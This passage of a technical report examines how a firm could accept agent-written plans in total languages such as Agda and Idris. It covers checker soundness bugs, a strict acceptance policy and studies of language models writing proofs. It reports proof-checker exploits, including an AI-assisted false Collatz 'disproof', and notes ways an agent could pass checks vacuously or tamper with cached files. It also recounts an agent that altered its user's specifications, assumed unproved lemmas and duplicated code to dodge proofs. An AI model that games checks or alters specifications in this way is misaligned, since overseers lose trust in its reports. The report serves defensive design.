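- On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whether a simple procedure on numbers always reaches 1. As skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts, Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data types. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a short proof of a contradiction.
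- On 9 September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. The cause was a faulty low-level function for cutting up text, not the kernel. The security firm found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

A second, independent checker helps catch accidental errors, because two such checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same plan. It is less effective against an author who is trying to get a false proof accepted, since that author can study both checkers. Lean (2026) notes that nanoda, an external checker for Lean proofs, didn't share the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both.

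### A checker that returns evidence

A termination checker usually answers yes or no, and a bug can make it accept a program it should reject. In his 2026 thesis at Delft University of Technology, Jacques built a checker that must also return evidence when it answers yes. It works on Agda Core, a small version of Agda that researchers are writing in Agda itself.

The checker tests the guard condition, a rule that one argument must shrink in every recursive call. For `overdue`, the evidence would be that this argument is the list of invoices and that the recursive call receives `rest`, a part of that list. The checker finds such evidence by labelling variables. It first labels each argument as unchanged in size. When the function takes an argument apart, the checker labels the pieces "decreasing". At each recursive call, it looks up the label of the variable in the chosen position. If the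 label isn't "decreasing", it tries the next argument.

The type of the evidence expresses the rule, so Agda would reject a checker that returned false evidence. Jacques could therefore write a simple version that tries every argument and sketch a faster search without changing the rule. He compiled the checker to Haskell, and it classified all his test functions correctly.

Jacques's verification of the termination checker doesn't include a proof that every function satisfying the rule ends, which was outside the scope of the thesis. The rule doesn't cover functions that call each other. It also requires the shrinking argument to be a variable, so it should accept `remindAll` but reject `calls`, which passes `next (reply tool)` to itself.

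Agda's real checker uses the size-change principle, for which Jacques has a specification but no running program. The evidence would be a graph of all the calls in the plan. Including calls that never happen is safe because they can only make the test harder to pass. One remaining obstacle is that Agda Core doesn't yet support functions that call each other. Another is that the rule refers to every possible cycle of calls, and there are infinitely many. An ordinary checker looks at the finite set of matrices that these cycles can produce, but a certified one needs a proof that this set is enough.

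For now, anyone who checks a plan like `drain`, which empties two queues, has to trust Agda's ordinary, unverified termination checker.

### An acceptance policy for plans

The firm can avoid most of these problems by accepting only a small part of the language. It should run the check itself, on a file that contains only the agent's plan, with a command such as this:

```
agda --safe --ignore-interfaces --no-libraries
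     --include-path=approved -W error Plan.agda
```

`--ignore-interfaces` makes Agda check imported modules again instead of reusing saved results, which an agent with access to the disk might have altered. Agda still uses the saved results for its built-in modules. `--no-libraries` excludes library files, which can set their own options. `-W error` turns every warning into a rejection.

The whole policy has four parts:

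| | Agda | Idris 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | one fixed version, currently 2.9.0 | one fixed version |
| Options | the command above, plus `--guardedness` for services | `--total` |
| Banned in plans | all pragmas, postulates, and code that runs during checking | all directives that start with `%`, `partial`, `covering`, `assert_total`, `assert_smaller`, `believe_me` |
| Imports | only modules in the firm's `approved` folder | only a fixed list of modules that the firm has read |

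Banning all pragmas is simpler than keeping a list of dangerous ones, and plans don't need them. The ban on code that runs during checking covers macros. Safe mode allows them, but the first Lean bug shows why they are a risk.

Staying on one version of the checker also keeps decisions consistent. The termination checker's default limit on how far it counts constructors rose from 1 to 3 in Agda 2.9.0, so that version may accept a plan that 2.8.0 rejected. When the firm upgrades, it should recheck its stored plans, because one of them may rely on a bug that the new version fixes.

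The firm should also write the plan's type and let the agent fill in only the definition. Rute mentions proofs that look convincing only because someone has added contradictory assumptions to the theorem. An agent could do the same by submitting a plan of type `Void -> Plan Nat`. It would pass every check, but the executor could never run it, because `Void` has no values to pass as the argument.

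If a bad plan still gets past the checker, the executor's limit of 1,000 tool calls will stop an endless series of reminders. The executor also needs a time limit for computing each step, because a plan that loops forever without making another call would never reach the call limit.

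## Can language models write plans in these languages?

A strict acceptance policy is useful only if agents can write plans that pass it. Language models learn to program mainly from public code, very little of which is in total languages. GitHub has about 24 million Python repositories but only 3,049 for Agda and 2,275 for Idris. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports these counts and measures how much the shortage matters for Idris.

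### GPT-5 on 56 Idris exercises

The study gave GPT-5 programming exercises from Exercism, a website that runs each submission against a set of tests. For each exercise, the model received the description and the first lines of the program. It solved 22 of the 56 Idris exercises (39 percent) on its first attempt. On the exercises that Idris shares with other languages, it solved 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, which has about 33,000 repositories.

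Li and Krishnamachari then tried several kinds of help on the unsolved exercises, each one separately:

| Help for GPT-5 | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| none | 22 |
| failed tests from Exercism, one round | 27 |
| failed tests from Exercism, five rounds | 27 |
| a manual of common errors, which GPT-5 wrote from its own mistakes | 30 |
| the Idris reference manual | 34 |
| compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

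(The paper calculates its gains from 23 solved exercises, not 22, so one of its figures is off by one.)

For the last method, a script compiled each program and sent the error messages back to GPT-5. Once the program compiled, the script ran the tests and sent back any failures. Most repairs addressed compiler errors, and a program that compiled usually needed few changes to pass the tests. In the two exercises that GPT-5 never solved, repairs kept causing new errors elsewhere.

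Most of the mistakes were basic. Of the 355 compiler errors from the first attempts, 123 were undefined names and 111 were expressions that Idris could interpret in more than one way. Only 11 were type mismatches. In one exercise, GPT-5 wrote `| otherwise` for the last case, which is Haskell syntax, and needed five rounds to produce a working program.

The score of 22 probably understates GPT-5's ability, because people don't write such programs in one go either. Backx, Juhošová and colleagues (2026) interviewed users of Agda, Rocq and Lean and found that they build programs step by step, interacting constantly with the compiler. An agent that writes plans would also have a compiler, so the score of 54, which GPT-5 reached with compiler feedback, is more relevant. But GPT-5 didn't get the same feedback in Python, so these scores don't show whether feedback closes the gap between the two languages.

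### Did the exercises require totality?

The paper probably did not require solutions to be total. The program template in the one prompt it prints contains neither `total` nor `%default total`, so Idris 2 would have checked only coverage. Only one of the 355 compiler errors concerned totality. A solution that used ordinary quicksort, which the totality checker rejects, could have counted as solved.

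The study therefore shows that GPT-5 could learn to write Idris that compiles, but not that it could learn to write total Idris. Repeating the study with `%default total` at the top of every file would be easy and much more informative about agent plans.

The template in the printed prompt also includes the solution to the exercise, two equations that apply an operation to every element of a list. The script may have read a file that already contained an answer. If other prompts had the same flaw, the first score is too high. Li and Krishnamachari warn that GPT-5 may also have seen some of the solutions during training.

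### Finding a quantity that shrinks

In *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, Medley and Manolios (2026) tested language models on termination proofs in ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. To supply the proof, the model has to find a measure, a formula whose value is a natural number that decreases with every recursive call.

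One of their examples could describe a firm's bank balance. The firm has a balance x and a monthly surplus y, which falls by one each month, and the function continues month by month until the balance is negative. The balance may rise at first. The surplus always falls, but since it can be negative, it could fall forever. A measure that works is (y + 1)² + 2x:

| | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
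|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance x | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Surplus y | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Measure | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The next month's values are x + y and y − 1, so the next measure is y² + 2x + 2y, one less than this month's. While the balance is at least zero, the measure can't be negative, so the function has to stop.

In the study, the model proposes a measure and ACL2s checks that the formula is valid. ACL2s then tries to prove that the measure falls. If the proof fails, ACL2s searches for a counterexample, meaning inputs for which the measure doesn't fall. The model receives the counterexample, or the details of the failed proof if ACL2s finds none, and tries again for up to 30 minutes.

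Medley and Manolios tested two models separately, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, both small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The basic benchmark has 42 functions from a university course and from competitions for termination checkers. The better model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 70 percent of the course problems and 93 percent of the competition problems. ACL2s' own analysis, which uses the size-change principle, solved 65 and 63 percent, respectively.

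The models might have memorised some of these solutions, so Medley and Manolios also generated hundreds of new functions by combining old ones. A "stacked" function, for example, has an extra argument that decides which of two functions it runs. Adding the measures for those two functions gives a measure for the stacked one. Yet gpt-oss-120b often failed on such combinations even when it could solve both parts, and telling it how to split the problem didn't help much.

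In the most successful design, ACL2s, rather than the model, splits a function into loops. It picks out a loop that it can't prove terminates, the model finds a measure for that loop, and ACL2s uses that measure to continue the proof. This design solved 39 percent more stacked functions than the best model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone.

The 39 percent is a relative gain, so if the model alone solved 100 functions, the combination would solve 139. A method that takes functions apart also has an advantage on stacked functions, so a plan with a single loop would probably gain less. For agent plans, the scores on the basic benchmark are more encouraging. The measure for `findBad`, the search for a faulty invoice, is the length of the list, which is much easier to find than (y + 1)² + 2x.

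### Are compiler errors a good teacher?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the agent try again. On this view, scarce training data is a minor problem because the compiler automatically gives the agent an exact correction for every mistake, even in parts of the language that the model has hardly seen.

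The Idris study supports this. The reference manual raised GPT-5's score to 34, and compiler errors raised it to 54. Unlike the manual, the errors identify the specific mistakes in the model's code. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) also describes an agent that lets general-purpose models write proofs in a language without extensive training on it. The agent displays the errors and remaining goals next to each step of the proof, so the model doesn't have to look them up by line number. A comparable agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much to run.

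More feedback doesn't always help. In the termination study, both models did best when they saw only the latest error, and adding the history of earlier attempts made them worse. For gpt-oss-120b, retrying with no feedback was among the four best settings. The model also sometimes got stuck. In one case it kept proposing the same formula with 3,121, then 3,122, then 3,123, although it had already noted that the formula failed for y = 1.

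The feedback must also come from the real compiler. Carranza, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoformalizing the calculation of $\pi_3(S^2)$*, connected an agent to Agda through a helper program. Of the agent's 711 calls to this program, 290 gave misleading results, and 70 of those reported success even though the reply contained an Agda error. The group had noticed the problem in advance and counted a file as finished only if it passed a short script that ran Agda directly.

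A termination error is also harder to fix than an undefined name. The message "possibly not terminating" identifies the function at fault but not which quantity should shrink, or whether any does. The easiest repairs are often bad, such as a false assertion or a page limit that silently drops 340 invoices. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) reports that agents changed how a function worked because the new version was easier to prove correct. The case that agents can learn from compiler errors is therefore strong for syntax and names, but weaker for loops that depend on a tool's answers, where the agent has to decide what the plan should do.

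### Newer models in Agda, Rocq and Lean

GPT-5 is well over a year old, and later models have written far larger formal developments. Results in Agda are the most relevant to total plans because Agda checks termination by default.

*Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned detailed proof sketches into Agda that passed the type checker and needed only minor cleanup. In June 2026, Carranza and colleagues had GPT-5.5 prove a well-known result about spheres. It wrote all the code, about 28,000 lines of Agda, in just over three weeks. The mathematicians had to prompt it repeatedly, and it got stuck on several hard steps until they pointed it to a Rocq library that already contained the proofs. *Logical Relations on Display* (2026) reports that by November its authors were using Claude Code for routine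 Agda, such as adapting existing code to a mirror-image case, and reviewing the results themselves.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 used Rocq to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Lean proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

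Weaker models without feedback do much worse. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each proof. The best model succeeded 12 percent of the time, and three never succeeded.

Idris and Dhall have attracted less attention. Nobody seems to have repeated the Idris study with a newer model or published a similar test for Dhall.

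### Does skill at proofs carry over to plans?

An Agda proof is itself a program, and its recursive functions must pass the same termination checker as a plan's. A model that can write 28,000 lines of Agda proofs should have little trouble with `remindAll`, which removes one invoice per call. Skill at writing Rocq and Lean proofs transfers less directly to writing plans, because those proofs usually consist of commands that tell the system how to construct the proof.

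The largest verification project of 2026 is even less like writing plans. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that this took a billion lines of Rocq. But people had already written the libraries in ordinary languages. A proof that a program never misuses memory also doesn't require the program to end.

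There is a deeper difference between the two tasks. If the statement of a theorem is right, any proof will do, however strange. This isn't true of plans:

```
invoicePlan : Plan Nat
invoicePlan = Done 0
```

This plan is total and has the right type, but it never sends a reminder.

Models do misunderstand tasks in this way. *AIProver* (2026) tested a system that translates theorems and their proofs from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. On 509 hard problems, the system produced 205 faithful translations and 173 files that compiled but stated the wrong theorem. In the Agda project, the first plan from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stated the main theorem incorrectly because the library numbers certain groups from zero. Claude Code corrected the statement.

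Success at proofs is good evidence that current models can satisfy a totality checker, but weak evidence that their plans will do what the user wants. A direct test would count how many of the plans that pass the checker also complete their task. Such a test may not exist yet. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which models agents' workflows in Lean, mentions no earlier work that described agents' behavior in a dependently typed language.

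### What repairs and proofs cost

Each round of repair delays the start of the plan. The Idris study fitted a line relating the number of attempts to program length. The line predicts about eight attempts for a 30-line program, although length explained only 14 percent of the variation. A customer in a chat might not wait that long. The delay hardly matters for the invoice plan, because a total plan handles every possible list of invoices, so the firm can make the repairs once and run the same plan every morning.

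Proofs cost more than programs. Spiwack had an agent write a small program in Rocq together with its proofs, and estimates that the proofs cost about 100 times as much as the program. He often used up his weekly model allowance in under two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results. *TLA-Verus* (2026) ran agents on 500 pairs of a specification and a property, and a proof typically cost between $1.67 and $2.07. The Agda project used about 2.08 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and cost $1,750, or roughly six cents per line of code.

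At that rate, a 50-line plan would cost about $3, and probably less, because proofs about invoices are easier than proofs about spheres. Most plans need no separate termination proof because their lists and countdowns visibly shrink. It seems sensible to let agents write proofs only for plans the firm will reuse, and to require a countdown in the rest.

### Can a person review the result?

Spiwack's program was a SAT solver, which decides whether the variables in a logical formula can be set so that the formula is true. He wrote the specifications and left almost all the code and all the proofs to the agent. The proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and he lost track of what was in it. The agent altered his specifications and assumed lemmas it should have proved. It once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. He concluded that he would have finished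 sooner by writing the program by hand, without proofs.

However, a reviewer doesn't have to read everything. Keles points out that the definitions and the model of the system they describe need outside review, but the proofs don't. For an agent plan, the reviewer would read the tools, their answer types and the plan itself. This is harder in Idris because proofs can sit in the middle of a plan. In `findBad`, the line that decides which half of the batch to search also contains the proof `LTESucc (LTESucc (rightFits rest))`. The agent could move this proof into a helper function, `rightIsShorter`, in a separate file. Spiwack similarly recommends keeping the statements that matter apart from the long proofs, so that any change to the statements stands out.

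Total languages such as Idris and Dhall help reviewers by requiring some explicit types. Idris requires a type for every top-level function, and Dhall requires one for every function argument. *A Language For Agents*, a blog post, says that many modern languages let programmers leave out types, which makes code hard to review without special tools. Because agents can easily write longer code, the post suggests accepting more code in exchange for less ambiguity.

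A second language model could help explain a plan but shouldn't decide whether it passes. *MathAdv* (2026) asked models whether pieces of Lean code would compile. All of the code was valid but deliberately misleading. GPT-5.5 was right 58 percent of the time and the DeepSeek models only 4 percent, even though models often understood the trick in the code.

The accountant probably knows the most about overdue invoices but may not read Idris. The firm could run `calls` on last month's invoices and show the accountant the resulting list of reminders. From the list, the accountant could tell if the plan does nothing or emails the wrong customers, but only in the cases that came up last month.
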